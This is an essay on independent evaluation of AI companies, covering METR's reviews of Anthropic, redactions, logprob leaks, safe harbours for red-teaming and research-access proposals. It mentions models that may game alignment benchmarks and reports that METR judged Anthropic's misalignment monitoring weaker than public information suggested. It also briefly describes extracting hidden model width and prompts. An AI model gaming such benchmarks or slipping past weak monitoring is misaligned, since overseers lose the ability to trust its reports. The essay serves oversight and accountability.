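METR's reviews of Anthropic give an early idea of how well these arrangements work. In October 2026, METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough. According to 春夏冬, METR had also seen examples of worrying behaviour, and of how the monitoring responded, that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its risk report. From these private examples, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than public information suggested. The older terms governing this review let Anthropic block publication or cut any part of it, but the company did neither.

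The next report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This time, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. It had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the set categories it had described three weeks before, so this assessment may have had separate terms.

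METR listed the kinds of important evidence it couldn't discuss and had the right to say whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly what is missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't examine it to reach their own.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on this kind of private judgement. She argues that the science of whether AI systems might escape human control is too young for auditors to check a company against agreed standards. For example, companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. Readers can trust an auditor's verdict in accounting partly because the methods are settled, whereas other researchers need to see the evidence about AI risk to work out what the methods should be.

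The leaks have an advantage here because anyone with an account could repeat a logprob test and argue about the result, as researchers have done with the estimates of model size. But this public evidence mostly doesn't address the questions safety researchers need answered. Cotra's argument is a better reason for companies to publish more of their safety evidence than for them to leave the leaks open.

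### Access by permission

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the more basic objection that no one can check a company that can dismiss them. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and close social ties to the industry. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have such ties and that it works from a research centre that also hosts employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way regulators place examiners in large banks, but those examiners work for the government, so a bank can't dismiss them.

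Money raises a similar problem. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly. In the long run, Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists yet. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Researchers can use a leak without the company's permission, and the company doesn't approve their staff or edit their results. This makes leaks seem more independent than embedded evaluation, but the company still controls the interface. The company can change the interface with little or no notice, as OpenAI and Google did with logprobs, or leave it in place and disguise the model's width. An embedded evaluator is harder to remove quietly. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR would presumably say so and newspapers would report it.

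So the objection to embedded evaluators is right, but it also applies to leaks. The remedy is access that the company can't withdraw, which probably requires a law. The companies' pledge to work with outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. How much this helps will depend on how often the Commission uses the power and whether it can find enough experts.

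Wider access also creates a security risk, because attackers could steal secrets from any evaluator who holds them. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody got any sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Having evaluators work on the company's own machines, as both companies now do, reduces this risk but makes the evaluators somewhat less independent.

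### Terms of service and safe harbours

Outside researchers may also be breaking a contract. OpenAI's terms have long forbidden customers from reverse-engineering its services or trying to discover their underlying components, including the models. Measuring a model's hidden size arguably violates these terms, and reconstructing a hidden prompt might too. Carlini's team had OpenAI's permission for its extraction. A researcher who tried something similar without permission could lose their account and possibly face legal action.

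In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that rules meant to stop misuse also deter honest safety research, because testing whether a model will do something forbidden usually means asking it to. They proposed that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers from account suspension, for instance by letting an independent body such as a university vouch for them. They considered company-run access programmes an inadequate substitute, because the company picks the participants and may favour friendly ones.

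In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI safety research from the part of US copyright law that forbids getting round technical locks. The Copyright Office concluded that the obstacles researchers had described came from the platforms' control of their own services, not from that law. In 2025, a follow-up paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a shared system for passing a report to every company it affects. The EU's code of practice, also from 2025, commits signatories not to retaliate against independent evaluators for their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. This protects only evaluators who have been given access under the code, not everyone with an account.

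A safe harbour wouldn't automatically cover research on every leak in this field. Researchers who found a way to extract weights, told the company and waited 90 days would look much like ordinary security researchers, but a team that regularly published the widths of current models for others to compare would have a harder time explaining which flaw it was reporting. Monitoring for changes should be the easiest case to protect because it uses the API as the company intended and exposes nobody's secrets.

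### Options between a leak and an embedded team

Several proposals would give researchers the useful part of what the interfaces revealed without reopening them to everyone.

The research APIs that Bucknall and Trager propose could give approved researchers logprobs, including for text the researchers supply. Many more people could then resume the calibration and rare-output measurements than could join an embedded team, and they could work from their own universities. Full lists of probabilities would still let them calculate a model's width, but the company would know who they were and could forbid them to publish it. Someone outside the company would need to be involved in approving researchers, or the process would have the favouritism that Longpre and colleagues complain of.

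Casper and colleagues describe a further step, in which auditors run white-box tools on the company's servers and get the results without being able to copy the weights. This would let auditors study activations, which logprobs can't replace. It would also need more engineering and closer supervision, since a badly designed tool could leak the weights.

Companies can also publish statistics instead of raw probabilities. In November 2026, OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz called "an excellent sign". Perplexity is calculated from logprobs and measures how well a model predicts text. These statistics reveal far less than an open interface, but readers have to trust the company's calculations.

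Bucknall and Trager also asked for stable model versions and clear information about which version a researcher is using. A public change log would extend that information to every customer. It would also make outside monitoring more useful, because researchers could set aside the logprob shifts the company had explained and ask about the rest.

Finally, a provider could give customers signed proof of which model it is serving, through the sealed hardware that Cai and colleagues favour or the third-party signature checks that Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta propose. Either could let customers check whether an embedded evaluator's report applies to the service they use, by confirming that the version answering them is the one METR or Transluce examined.
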